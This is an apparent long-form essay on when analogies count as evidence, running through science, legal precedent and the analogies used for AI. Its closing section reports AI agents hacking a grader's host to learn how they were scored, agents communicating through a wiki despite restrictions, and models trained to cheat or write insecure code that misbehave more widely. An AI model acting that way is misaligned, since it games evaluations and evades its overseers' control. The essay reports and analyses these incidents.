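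Priestley therefore had more than a resemblance. An inverse-square law predicts no force inside a charged shell, and a different power of distance would give a different result. Henry Cavendish confirmed the law in the 1770s, finding that the exponent was within about 0.02 of 2, but didn't publish. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured the force directly in 1785. The analogy with gravity led Priestley to the right calculation, but once somebody has done that calculation for electricity, the evidence no longer depends on the analogy.

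The experiment near Paris proved Franklin right about pointed metal. He also hoped that pointed rods would drain a cloud's charge before lightning could strike, because a needle drains the charge from a ball on a workbench. But a thundercloud is much too big for a rod to drain. Rods protect buildings by giving lightning a safe path to the ground, which Franklin had also suggested.

### Darwin and the breeders

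Pigeon breeders had produced birds as different as pouters and fantails by choosing which birds to mate. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin argued that the struggle for existence does something similar in nature. The next year he wrote to his former teacher John Henslow that natural selection was "in some very slight degree, in itself probable", and that he could then test whether it explained a large number of facts.

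The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that the analogy only made the hypothesis worth investigating, and that confirmation came from what natural selection explained, such as the distribution of species. It notes that two scholars, Richards and Gildenhuys, reject this account of Darwin's reasoning. On one alternative account, Darwin saw breeding as an actual case of selection, not just something similar to it. Breeding would then be direct evidence of what selection can do with inherited differences, and Darwin would only have to show that selection also happens in nature.

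We can't tell from the letter how much weight Darwin gave the analogy by itself, because he mentioned the struggle for existence and the variability of organisms in the same sentence. The evidence from breeding was also incomplete, because breeders had made new varieties of pigeon but no new species, as Darwin's ally Thomas Huxley pointed out.

Biologists have since watched natural selection happen. In 1977 a drought on a Galápagos island left finches with mostly large, hard seeds, and birds with bigger beaks survived more often. Beaks in the next generation were about 4% larger. Someone who knows this no longer needs the analogy with pigeon breeding to show that selection works in the wild.

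### A coincidence in the hydrogen spectrum

The physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks seemed to get excellent support in 1871, when George Johnstone Stoney found the kind of whole-number ratios they were looking for. The frequencies of three of hydrogen's four main visible lines are almost exactly in the ratio 20 to 27 to 32. On the same scale, the fourth is at 30.24.

In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula that fits all four. In modern terms, the frequencies are proportional to 1/4 − 1/*n*², where *n* is 3, 4, 5 or 6. That gives 5/36, 3/16, 21/100 and 2/9 or, multiplied by 144, 20, 27, 30.24 and 32. Stoney's whole numbers were real, but they didn't come from anything like a vibrating string. Quantum theory later explained the formula. An atom gives off light when it drops from one energy level to another, and the light's frequency depends on the difference between the two levels.

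The analogy between sound and light failed even though it rested on a real causal connection. Sound can't travel without something to vibrate, so physicists inferred that light needed a medium too, which they called the ether. Norton argues that a general warning about weak analogies would hardly have helped them, because this one seemed strong until they had more facts.

A misleading analogy can also last because researchers collect data that fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this warning from the historian Nancy Stepan, who studied how nineteenth-century scientists compared women with supposedly "lower" races.

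### The failures nobody remembers

We can't work out how reliable analogies are from famous cases like these. A scientist whose analogy leads nowhere usually drops it, and historians rarely hear about it. Suppose that 10% of scientific analogies lead to a true conclusion, and that historians know about 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Half of the analogies they know about would then be successes.

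To estimate a success rate for analogies, we need a field where people record the failures too. Medical research is one of the better ones, because researchers publish many of their animal results and others can check what happened when doctors tried the same treatments on people.

### From animals to people

The broadest recent count is by Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*. They gathered 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 human diseases. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, studied a narrower field, treatments for acute injuries such as burns and damaged spinal cords, tested on small animals between 1990 and 2010. The results depend enormously on what counts as success:

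| Review | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ineichen and colleagues | treatments that reached any human study | 50% |
| | treatments that reached a randomized trial | 40% |
| | treatments that won approval | 5% |
| Entwistle and colleagues | animal studies that led to a human trial | 20% |
| | drugs approved for the tested use, as the first of their kind | 3.6% |
| | drugs approved anywhere for any use | 49% |

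(The first three rows cover treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier. The last two cover 83 drugs with enough human data to classify.)

Ineichen and colleagues also report an 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. This figure is a ratio that compares the share of human studies with positive results to the share of animal studies with positive results. It doesn't mean that 86% of the treatments that worked in animals worked in people. A treatment with positive results in half of its animal studies and half of its human studies would have a perfect ratio of 1, even if a coin toss had decided every result.

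Among the treatments in that comparison, 79% of animal studies were positive, but only 50% of randomized trials, which assign treatments by chance. Approval is harder still because it requires good evidence that a drug is effective and safe enough. Ineichen and colleagues think the gap exists mainly because many animal studies and early human trials are badly designed in ways that make treatments look better than they are. If so, animal studies and early human trials can agree and both be wrong.

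Some of the differences between the animals and the patients were avoidable. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In cardiac arrest studies, animals typically got the drug after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. For 49 treatments, the first animal experiment came after the first human trial, so it couldn't have been the reason for the trial.

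Promising results in animals can fail to hold in humans. The hormone progesterone did well in many studies of rodents with brain injuries, but it didn't help patients in two large trials with a total of 2,077 people.

Animal results can be useful evidence even if few of the compounds that work in animals become approved drugs. Suppose one in 1,000 untested compounds would make a good drug, compared with one in 20 of those that work in animals. Success in animals would then make a compound 50 times as likely to be a good drug. To measure the real effect, we would also need to know how often compounds that fail in animals would have worked in people, and companies rarely find out.

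We know a little more about harmful effects. *Six decades of evidence*, a contribution to a dispute about animal testing, cites an analysis in which animal tests detected 48% of the toxic effects found in people (their sensitivity) and found no effect in 84% of the cases where people had none (their specificity). These rates and the analysis's other figures imply that a toxic effect in animals raised the probability of one in people from about 20% to 43%, while its absence lowered the probability to about 14%.

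This is real evidence, though far from proof. The figures also leave out compounds that companies dropped after animal tests, so we can't tell how many of those would have been safe for people.

### Black holes in the laboratory

Doctors can eventually check a result from mice by treating people. Some physicists and philosophers claim that an analogy can confirm a hypothesis even when nobody can check it directly. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off radiation, as warm objects do. Nobody has detected it, because it would be far too weak to pick out from the radiation left over from the early universe. The calculation also has a weakness, because it traces the radiation back to wavelengths so short that physicists expect their current theories of space and time to fail.

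In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying fluids that behave like black holes. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) gives the example of water draining from a bathtub with a loudspeaker below the drain. If the water runs down faster than sound can travel up through it, no sound gets out, just as no light escapes from a black hole.

When a fluid speeds up past the speed of sound, the equations for sound in it have the same form as the equations for light near a black hole. Hawking's calculation therefore predicts that the fluid will give off faint sound. Both calculations rely on equations that may not hold at very short wavelengths, and the fluid equations do fail there because they ignore atoms. If the fluid radiates anyway, perhaps black holes do too.

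The philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argue that such experiments can confirm Hawking's prediction. With Stephan Hartmann, they put the argument in Bayesian form in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016). In their analysis, Hawking's model of black holes and the matching model of the fluid share an assumption, X, that physics at the shortest wavelengths makes no significant difference to the radiation. If X is true, both models are more likely to be right. Radiation from the fluid supports the fluid model, which supports X, which in turn supports Hawking's model.

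Suppose, with invented numbers, that X has a probability of 0.5. The fluid radiates with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.4 if it is false. Hawking's model is right with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false, so its initial probability is 0.6. If physicists see the fluid radiate, the probability of X rises to 2/3 and the probability of Hawking's model rises to 0.7. The same result in a different kind of system would raise the probability of Hawking's model to 0.78. But no number of these experiments could raise it above 0.9, because the model has a 0.1 probability of being wrong even if X is true.

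Dardashti and colleagues also prove that, other things being equal, physicists learn more about black holes from a laboratory system they understand less well. If they are already confident in their model of a fluid, they learn little about X from seeing the fluid radiate.

### Whether the argument assumes what is in doubt

Crowther and colleagues object that fluid experiments can only show that anything correctly described by current black hole theory will radiate. Physicists want to know whether the theory correctly describes real black holes, which the experiments can't show. They think the Bayesian model assumes part of the answer by linking X to black holes. Someone who accepts that link could keep getting more confident "without ever looking at a black hole".

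They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. Some philosophers think that anything organized in the right way is conscious, perhaps even the population of China if its members exchanged signals as brain cells do. In a model like the one for black holes, each conscious human we observe would make a conscious China a little more probable. A philosopher who rejects the theory would reply that observing humans doesn't address the question.

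Applied strictly, this objection rules out too much. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, reply that Galileo had no independent proof that light behaves on the Moon as it does on Earth, but the shadows he saw were still evidence of lunar mountains. Ordinary experiments also need such assumptions. Researchers study the Earth's core by squeezing and heating small samples of iron in a laboratory, and they have to assume that iron in the core behaves the same way.

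However, Crowther and colleagues have found the weakest part of the argument, which is that the model uses a single X for fluids and for space and time when there might be two separate facts. It might be that atoms don't affect the radiation from a fluid but the unknown fine structure of space prevents a black hole from radiating. Winsberg himself conceded to Quanta Magazine (2019) that space and time might depart from smoothness in ways nobody has imagined.

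We can add this doubt to the invented numbers by supposing that there is only a 0.1 probability that a single fact covers both systems, and that otherwise experiments on the fluid are no evidence about black holes. The first experiment then raises the probability of Hawking's model from 0.6 to only 0.61, and no number of experiments can raise it above 0.63. With iron, the probability that a single fact covers both cases is close to 1.

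Later work has mostly been cautious. Nappo and Cangiotti regard the fluid experiments as an ordinary argument by analogy, like one from mice to humans, which gives Hawking's prediction limited support. They point out that the main theoretical argument for X, a 2005 calculation by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold, holds only under certain conditions, and nobody knows whether black holes meet them. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) calls the support from such arguments "very weak", but adds that further experiments could strengthen it.

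Evans and Thébault, in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, defend the experiments by comparing Hawking radiation with the nuclear reactions inside stars, which nobody can reach either. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we can't confirm claims about things we can't reach. But physicists have detected neutrinos straight from the reactions in the Sun, and no Hawking radiation from a black hole.

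Physicists also disagree about some of the laboratory results. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported signs of quantum Hawking radiation in an ultracold gas. Ulf Leonhardt, who works on similar experiments with light, called that result a "statistical artefact" in Physics World's *Thermal spectrum of analogue black hole puts Hawking radiation in a new light*. In 2026 Leonhardt and colleagues published an experiment that used light to imitate a black hole. According to Live Science's *Smaller than the tiniest scale in nature*, the radiation kept the spectrum Hawking predicted even under extreme conditions, but the team had not yet tested its quantum features.

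### When an analogy is more than a suggestion

An analogy can confirm a hypothesis when researchers get new results from the source and have a reason, apart from the resemblance, to expect those results to carry over. New results also avoid the problem of old evidence. Shared equations give engineers an excellent reason to apply what they learn from water in pipes to a planned structure. Researchers who squeeze iron also have a good reason to apply their results. Researchers who study fluid black holes get new results too, but they have a much weaker reason to apply them to real black holes.

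If no theory covers both cases, a record of earlier predictions can justify relying on an analogy. Toxicologists don't fully understand why rats and people react differently to a drug, but they can count how often harm in animals correctly predicted harm in people. The record is useful only if it includes the failures and the new case is reasonably similar to the old ones. Fluid experiments have no such record for Hawking radiation, because nobody has been able to check their predictions against a black hole.

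## How courts choose between competing analogies

A judge who can't choose between two analogies still has to rule for one side, while a scientist can wait for more evidence. Both sides often offer an analogy, especially when the technology is new. Maas's *AI is Like…* recounts, for example, that in lawsuits over AI image generators, artists have called the programs collage tools, while others compare them to an inspector who only takes measurements of the art. Judges also have to publish their reasons, so we can see how they choose.

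### A snail, a lift and a crane

In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer from an opaque bottle in a Scottish café and fell ill. She said there was a decomposing snail in the bottle. A friend had bought the drink, so Donoghue had no contract with anyone, and she sued the manufacturer. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that she was entitled to damages if her story was true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the principle, manufacturers must take reasonable care if carelessness could foreseeably harm consumers who have no chance to examine the product first.

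In 1941 a court extended this principle to engineers whose careless repairs had made a lift (elevator) collapse. But in another case, the court refused to apply it when a defective crane fatally injured a workman who had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The judges asked whether the injured person could have checked for the danger. The workman could, but the person in the lift could not, and neither could the person who drank the ginger beer. If the judges had counted similarities instead, they would probably have grouped the lift with the crane, because a lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer.

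A decision like *Donoghue* is a precedent, which means that it settles a disputed point of law and that certain later courts must follow it in cases that are relevantly the same. The part they must follow is called the ratio. It consists roughly of the ruling and the facts that the ruling depends on. Judges rarely state it in one sentence, so later lawyers have to work it out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* uses the ginger beer to show how hard that can be. The drink was a beverage, but it was also something to consume, an article for human use, and a thing that could injure people if someone made it carelessly. Each description gives a different rule:

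| If the rule covers | A bad pie | Underwear that causes a rash | A badly repaired lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| beverages | no | no | no |
| things people eat or drink | yes | no | no |
| articles for human use | yes | yes | arguably |
| anything that carelessness can make dangerous | yes | yes | yes |

Courts later accepted claims over underwear and the lift, so the first two rules were too narrow. The reasoning in *Donoghue* already pointed to a broader rule, because it did not depend on the product being a drink.

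### Following, distinguishing and extending

The crane case fell outside the *Donoghue* principle, which applied only to people who couldn't examine the product. Sometimes a court "distinguishes" a precedent, declining to follow it even though the new case does fit its ratio.

Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property. A court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing for it, must give it back, even though she didn't know anything was wrong. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but he has since used the property as security for a loan. The second court may rule that someone who has relied on a gift in this way can keep it.

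The second court's new rule must keep the old rule's conditions, add to them, and still give the same result in the first case. So the court can't use honesty as its reason for letting the second recipient keep the property, since the first recipient acted honestly too. If honesty were enough, the first decision would have been wrong, and only a court with the power to overrule it may say so.

When a new case falls outside the ratio of every precedent, lawyers can still argue from a similar one. The analogy gives the court a reason to decide the same way but doesn't bind it, and a close analogy gives a stronger reason than a remote one. If people can lawfully consent to a tattoo, that strongly suggests they can consent to a decorative brand. The analogy between boxing and sadomasochism is much more remote, although both involve people who agree to be hurt. Closeness also depends on the legal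 question, so a knife is like a gun if the question is about weapons but like a teaspoon if it is about cutlery.

### Whether the cases or the rule do the work

In 1993 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended judges who reason from case to case without a complete theory of the subject. Two judges may disagree about why free speech matters and still agree that a new protest is like one the courts protected last year. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. He also thought people are often surer of their judgments about particular cases than of any theory that would explain them. A court whose members have different philosophies could hardly function if it had to settle first principles in every case.

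Agreements of this kind may not extend to other cases. If one judge thinks the lift is like the ginger beer because the passenger couldn't inspect it, and another thinks so because engineering firms can afford insurance, they will disagree about the crane even though they agree about the lift.

Scott Brewer, a legal philosopher, gave a more structured account in 1996. On his view, a judge infers a rule from the earlier cases that would explain their outcomes. The judge then tests the rule against the reasons for having it, revises it if necessary, and applies it to the new case.

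In a New York case from 1896, the court chose between two analogies by looking at the reason for a rule. A thief had stolen money from a passenger's locked cabin on a steamboat. A steamboat carries passengers, like a train, and rents them rooms, like an inn. Innkeepers had to repay guests for such thefts even if they had not been careless, but railroads had to repay passengers in sleeping cars only if the railroad had been careless. The law was strict with innkeepers because guests had to trust them with their belongings, and a dishonest innkeeper had plenty of chances to steal. That reason also applied to a private cabin, but less well to a berth in a sleeping car, which passengers knew had only a curtain between it and the aisle. The court therefore applied the innkeepers' rule to the steamboat.

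Skeptics such as the legal philosopher Larry Alexander reply that the rule alone decides the case. Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so a judge who calls them relevantly similar must already be relying on a rule, or on a moral judgment about what the law should be. Alexander also objects to principles that judges construct to fit past decisions, because if some of those decisions were mistaken, a principle that fits them all will be mistaken too.

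Other philosophers reject the view that precedents are rules, and Stevens (2016), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, finds it untenable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishing is hard for rule-based theories to explain, because it lets even a lower court narrow what a higher court decided.

The skeptics are right that similarity alone can't justify a ruling. If the New York court had said only that a steamboat feels more like an inn, the steamboat company would have had no reason to accept the result. But the earlier cases also helped. The sleeping car showed that the rule "anyone who gives a traveler a bed must repay thefts" was too broad, which a judge who had thought only about inns might not have noticed.

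### A phone in a pocket

American police do not need a warrant to search someone they arrest. In 1973 the US Supreme Court allowed a search in which an officer had opened a crumpled cigarette packet from an arrested driver's pocket and found heroin. In 2009 police in San Diego arrested David Riley, looked through his smartphone and found evidence that helped convict him over a shooting. When his case, *Riley v. California*, reached the Supreme Court in 2014, the government argued that searching a phone's data was "materially indistinguishable" from searching other things people carry.

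Chief Justice John Roberts answered that this was like saying the same of a horseback ride and a flight to the moon. Both get you from one place to another, he wrote, but little else justifies grouping them.

The Court then returned to the reasons for the old rule, which were that an arrested person might reach for a weapon or destroy evidence. Data can't hurt an officer, and once the police have the phone, its owner can't delete anything from it. Someone else might erase the data remotely, but the police can switch the phone off or put it in a bag that blocks signals. Searching the data is also a much greater invasion of privacy, because an ordinary phone of the time could hold millions of pages of text. The justices ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search a phone's data. They still let officers examine the phone itself, in case someone has hidden a razor blade in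 its case, because the concern about weapons still applies.

The government also suggested letting police look at any data that had a paper equivalent. Police could look at the photographs on a phone, for instance, because people used to carry photographs in their wallets. The Court replied that a wallet might hold one or two photographs and a phone thousands. So a difference in quantity alone can be critical. Under this rule, judges would also have to decide such questions as whether an email is equivalent to a letter.

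### Schoolchildren and language models

Quantity was also the issue when two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether AI companies may train language models on books without permission. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* on June 23, 2025, and Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* two days later. Both cases depended on fair use, a defense in American law that allows some copying of protected works. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

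In *Bartz*, the authors were the first to compare the model to a human learner. They argued that training Claude on their books was like using the books to train a person to read and write, so they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that readers may have to pay to get a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

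The authors also said AI would produce an explosion of books competing with theirs. Alsup assumed it would, but he thought they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Chhabria called this analogy "inapt" because a language model lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He thought the main purpose of copyright law was to preserve people's incentive to create, and that a flood of AI books could destroy that incentive even if none of them copied anyone's text. He called this harm market dilution. He wrote that it probably wouldn't hurt sales of Agatha Christie's books, but it might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

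| Question | Alsup | Chhabria |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI produce many competing books? | assumed so | thought it likely |
| Does copyright law count such competition as harm, if the new books don't copy the old ones? | no | yes, because they can still take sales |
| Are schoolchildren a good comparison on this point? | yes | no |

The judges disagreed on the second question, which is about law, not AI. If we let children learn from books because everyone is entitled to, the number of competitors that result doesn't matter. But a language model's speed is a critical difference if we let them learn because few pupils become serious rivals to the authors they read. Both explanations allow schools to teach writing, so the comparison with schoolchildren can't show which is right, and Alsup's conclusion has to rest on his principle about competition.

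Chhabria also considered a closer comparison, to a professor who copies a book for a student. Unlike Alsup's analogy, this one includes some copying, which copyright law restricts. He found two differences. A model learns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read. And anyone can use the finished model, so Meta's copying could multiply creative expression far more than teaching one student would. This second difference helped Meta when he considered the purpose of the copying, but much the same difference counted against the company when he considered the market.

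Rejecting a bad analogy had shown Chhabria what the authors needed to prove, but Meta still won because the authors had offered no evidence that its models were diluting the market for their books. Meta's expert had found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales. Chhabria added that the right comparison was with a world where companies trained language models without copyrighted books, not a world without language models.

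Writers' organizations disagreed about the ruling. The Authors Guild welcomed Chhabria's rejection of the "flawed comparison" with teaching people. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) replied that AI has so far tended to enhance human work more than replace it. That may be true of research but not of romance novels, which is one reason Chhabria expected the answer to vary by kind of book.

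### Later rulings

Alsup and Chhabria have equal rank, so neither had to follow the other. An appeals court could have chosen between them, but Anthropic settled. Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and had ordered a trial over the library. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026, and calls it a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed material. But the trial would have been about piracy, so the settlement provides little evidence about whether training is like teaching.

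The first American appeals ruling on AI training and fair use came in another dispute, between Thomson Reuters and the startup Ross Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. Ross used headnotes to train a competing research tool. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them. The ABA Journal reports that he was revising his own 2023 opinion and acknowledged that he had been wrong.

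The authors suing Anthropic cited this decision, but Alsup distinguished it because Ross had used one tool for finding court opinions to build another, whereas Claude writes new text. He was also free to disagree with the decision because it came from a court in Delaware.

Judges on the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit spent much of the June 2026 hearing of Ross's appeal on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw, according to Ritti and Whitford's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (2026). On September 29 they upheld the ruling against Ross (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). They called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and stressed that it was not about generative AI, which writes new content.

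Lawyers now disagree about how broadly to read that decision, as they once did with the ginger beer. Mills says the court ruled that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the material exists or is emerging. Such a rule would cover many language models and conflict with both California rulings. Chhabria had called that reasoning circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee. On a narrower reading, the decision covers only companies that copy a product to build a direct rival. The court's remark about generative AI supports the narrower reading. But in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a post for a group that represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) sees a threat to generative AI companies too. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that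 copyright lawyers expect the ruling's reach to be tested almost immediately. Even a broad reading would not bind the judges in California, who are bound by a different appeals court.

### What carries over to disputes about facts

The two California judges disagreed, but each stated a principle and said which difference mattered under it, so anyone can see what the disagreement is about. People arguing about whether AI will be safe can do the same.

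People who argue about AI by analogy can also borrow the limits courts place on distinguishing a precedent. Suppose a critic of the evolution analogy says that human desires drifted away from spreading genes only because natural selection had to work through a small genome. The critic is in effect proposing a narrower rule, that training produces unintended goals only when it works indirectly. That rule has to fit the other known cases, and it doesn't fit the program that learned to run to the end of a video game level instead of to the coin, because gradient descent adjusted that program's network directly. The critic can still say that a direct method makes unintended goals less likely, but not that it rules them out.

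Other parts of the legal method don't apply to forecasting, because courts have goals besides getting the right answer. They often follow a precedent even when they think it was wrong, partly because people need to be able to predict how courts will rule. A forecaster who decides that last year's analogy was bad should drop it.

Some legal questions may also have more than one acceptable answer. If someone unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle, some legal systems let the buyer keep it and others return it to the owner, and neither is necessarily mistaken. Each system mainly needs to pick one answer and apply it to everyone. But whether a training method gives a model dangerous goals does not vary by country. The Supreme Court could settle whether training is like teaching under American copyright law, but a ruling cannot settle how many readers will choose AI novels over human ones.

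Judges also need a rule for ties. A company that claims fair use has to prove it, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Someone predicting what AI will do can instead give both outcomes a probability of 50%. A government deciding whether to allow a new AI system is more like the judge because it has to choose a default, but that choice is not evidence about whether the system is safe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that legal analogies work only because judges already agree on much. They have similar training, and the selection process excludes many people with unusual views. People who argue about AI come from machine learning, economics, philosophy and many other fields, and they often disagree about what counts as evidence, so they need to spell out reasons that a judge writing for other judges could leave unstated.

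## Whether the leading analogies for AI have changed with the evidence

Judge Bibas reversed his own ruling on Ross Intelligence and admitted he had been wrong. People who use analogies for AI seldom admit such mistakes, but the analogies they favor have changed a good deal since 1960. If people choose analogies for their accuracy, these changes should follow discoveries about how AI systems behave.

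### Brooms, wishes and slaves

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener used stories about magic to warn about machines that learn. In one, a sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In another, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as consolation money after his son dies in factory machinery. Wiener thought such stories treat magic as "literal-minded". In his industrial version, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

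Wiener's best evidence came from checkers programs that learned from past games. They could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, although they were clumsy at finishing off an opponent. This showed that a machine could surpass its designer at a task, but not that machines would take orders literally. A clear example of literal obedience came in 2016, when OpenAI rewarded a program for its score in a boat-racing game. The boat circled, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

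The analogy between AI and magic that grants wishes literally was a good guide to programs that maximize a score, but a poor guide to how language models interpret requests. These models have learned from human writing what people usually mean, so someone who asks a chatbot how to get £200 will probably get advice about selling old furniture.

### Evolution and hidden goals

During the 2010s, as neural networks improved, some researchers began to worry less about badly worded orders and more about goals that nobody had written down. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) used human evolution to explain how training might produce a system with goals of its own. The analogy implied that a system could do well in training and then competently pursue a different goal in a new situation. Two years later, researchers reported on the program that ran to the end of a video game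 level instead of to the coin. This is one of the few cases in which an analogy about AI led to a prediction before the behavior was observed.

The evolution analogy also suggests that AIs' goals will be strange, but much of what chatbots have done wrong looks familiar. For example, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seems to get worse when it does.

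### Actors, aliens and animals

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people had to make sense of a program that could talk like almost anyone. Yudkowsky called the chatbot's character a role that an unseen actress was playing for now. Others drew language models as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Cotra's chimpanzee comes from the same period. All three comparisons imply that a model's friendly manner is weak evidence of what is behind it. If they are right, signs of other goals should appear when the model has no need to seem friendly.

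Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare a language model to an author or actor who can produce many characters, one of which is the helpful assistant. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without saying so, it also began to express a wish to harm humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code. The actor comparison explains both results, because secretly sabotaging code is a sign of bad character and following a request isn't.

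They also found some evidence against the strongest version of the shoggoth. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, and showed no sign of a hidden plan. But another test showed that the assistant's preferences can affect text that isn't the assistant's. In it, a user writes that if a coin lands heads, the model should solve a dice problem, and if it lands tails, the model should plan the poisoning of a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5, continuing the user's own text, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its training as an assistant, the same model typically gave about even odds in many variants of this test.

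Marks and colleagues say that behavior unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their view. This is a rather weak test, since fiction includes murderers, aliens and treacherous robots. They also attribute some inhuman mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to the actor's limited ability.

A better test is whether changing the character changes behavior in every context. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that training at the level of character "generalizes well" (quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). By December Lindsey, one of Marks's co-authors, was reporting that attempts to shape Claude's character often worked only in narrow contexts. That is some evidence against the comparison, or at least against the idea that developers can easily choose the character.

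Old analogies can also contaminate the evidence. When researchers began an answer for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made this the standard example of a misaligned goal in 2003. Marks and colleagues think the model learned this example from stories about AI, so its answer doesn't confirm Bostrom's argument.

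### Employees and normal technology

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. That April, Narayanan and Kapoor described AI as a normal technology, a tool that people can and should keep under control. If an agent is like an employee, it should be able to do a whole job and should respect workplace rules.

AI agents have been better at doing their jobs than at following rules. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies by 2026. But that summer, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded on a test. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions.

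These incidents were also awkward for the normal technology view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. But they kept their framework, partly because the agents' misbehavior was discovered while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm.

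### Geniuses, Treebeard and a race

Amodei's January essay called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" for our species, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The essay also used the comparison to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, by Quartz's count. That comparison implies that AI systems will coordinate with one another. The agents on the wiki did coordinate, but in a way that barely resembled a country. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

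In September President Trump told the United Nations that he wanted to call AI "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it "wins". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, cites the speech as one of many misleading ways of talking about AI. The analogy of a race between countries implies almost nothing about AI systems, so tests of models can hardly count as evidence against it.

Sinha also objects to calling the agents "rogue", and others went further in 2026. Ford (2026) recounts in *What should AI be to us?* that the Associated Press told journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". Weatherby (2026), in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, criticized Anthropic researchers for comparing a model that learns to cheat with Edmund in *King Lear*, who is called base and decides to act that way.

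The Edmund comparison is more useful to researchers than Weatherby allows, because it predicts something they can check, that a model which learns to cheat at one thing will misbehave at others. "It's a computer program" is true but doesn't predict this, though the Associated Press's rule may still be sensible for news stories.

### What the public compared AI to

The largest record of the public's metaphors is *From tools to thieves*, by Myra Cheng, Angela Lee and colleagues. They recruited 12,933 Americans online between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each of 12 months, and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like". After removing answers that a chatbot seemed to have written, among others, they had 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 types, including these:

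| AI is like | Share of answers | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| a tool | 10% | none clear |
| a brain | 10% | none clear |
| a search engine | 9% | fell |
| an assistant | 8% | rose |
| a computer | 7% | fell |
| a genie or other magical being | 4% | none clear |
| a child | 4% | rose |
| a teacher | 3% | rose |
| a friend | 2% | rose |
| an animal | 2% | none clear |

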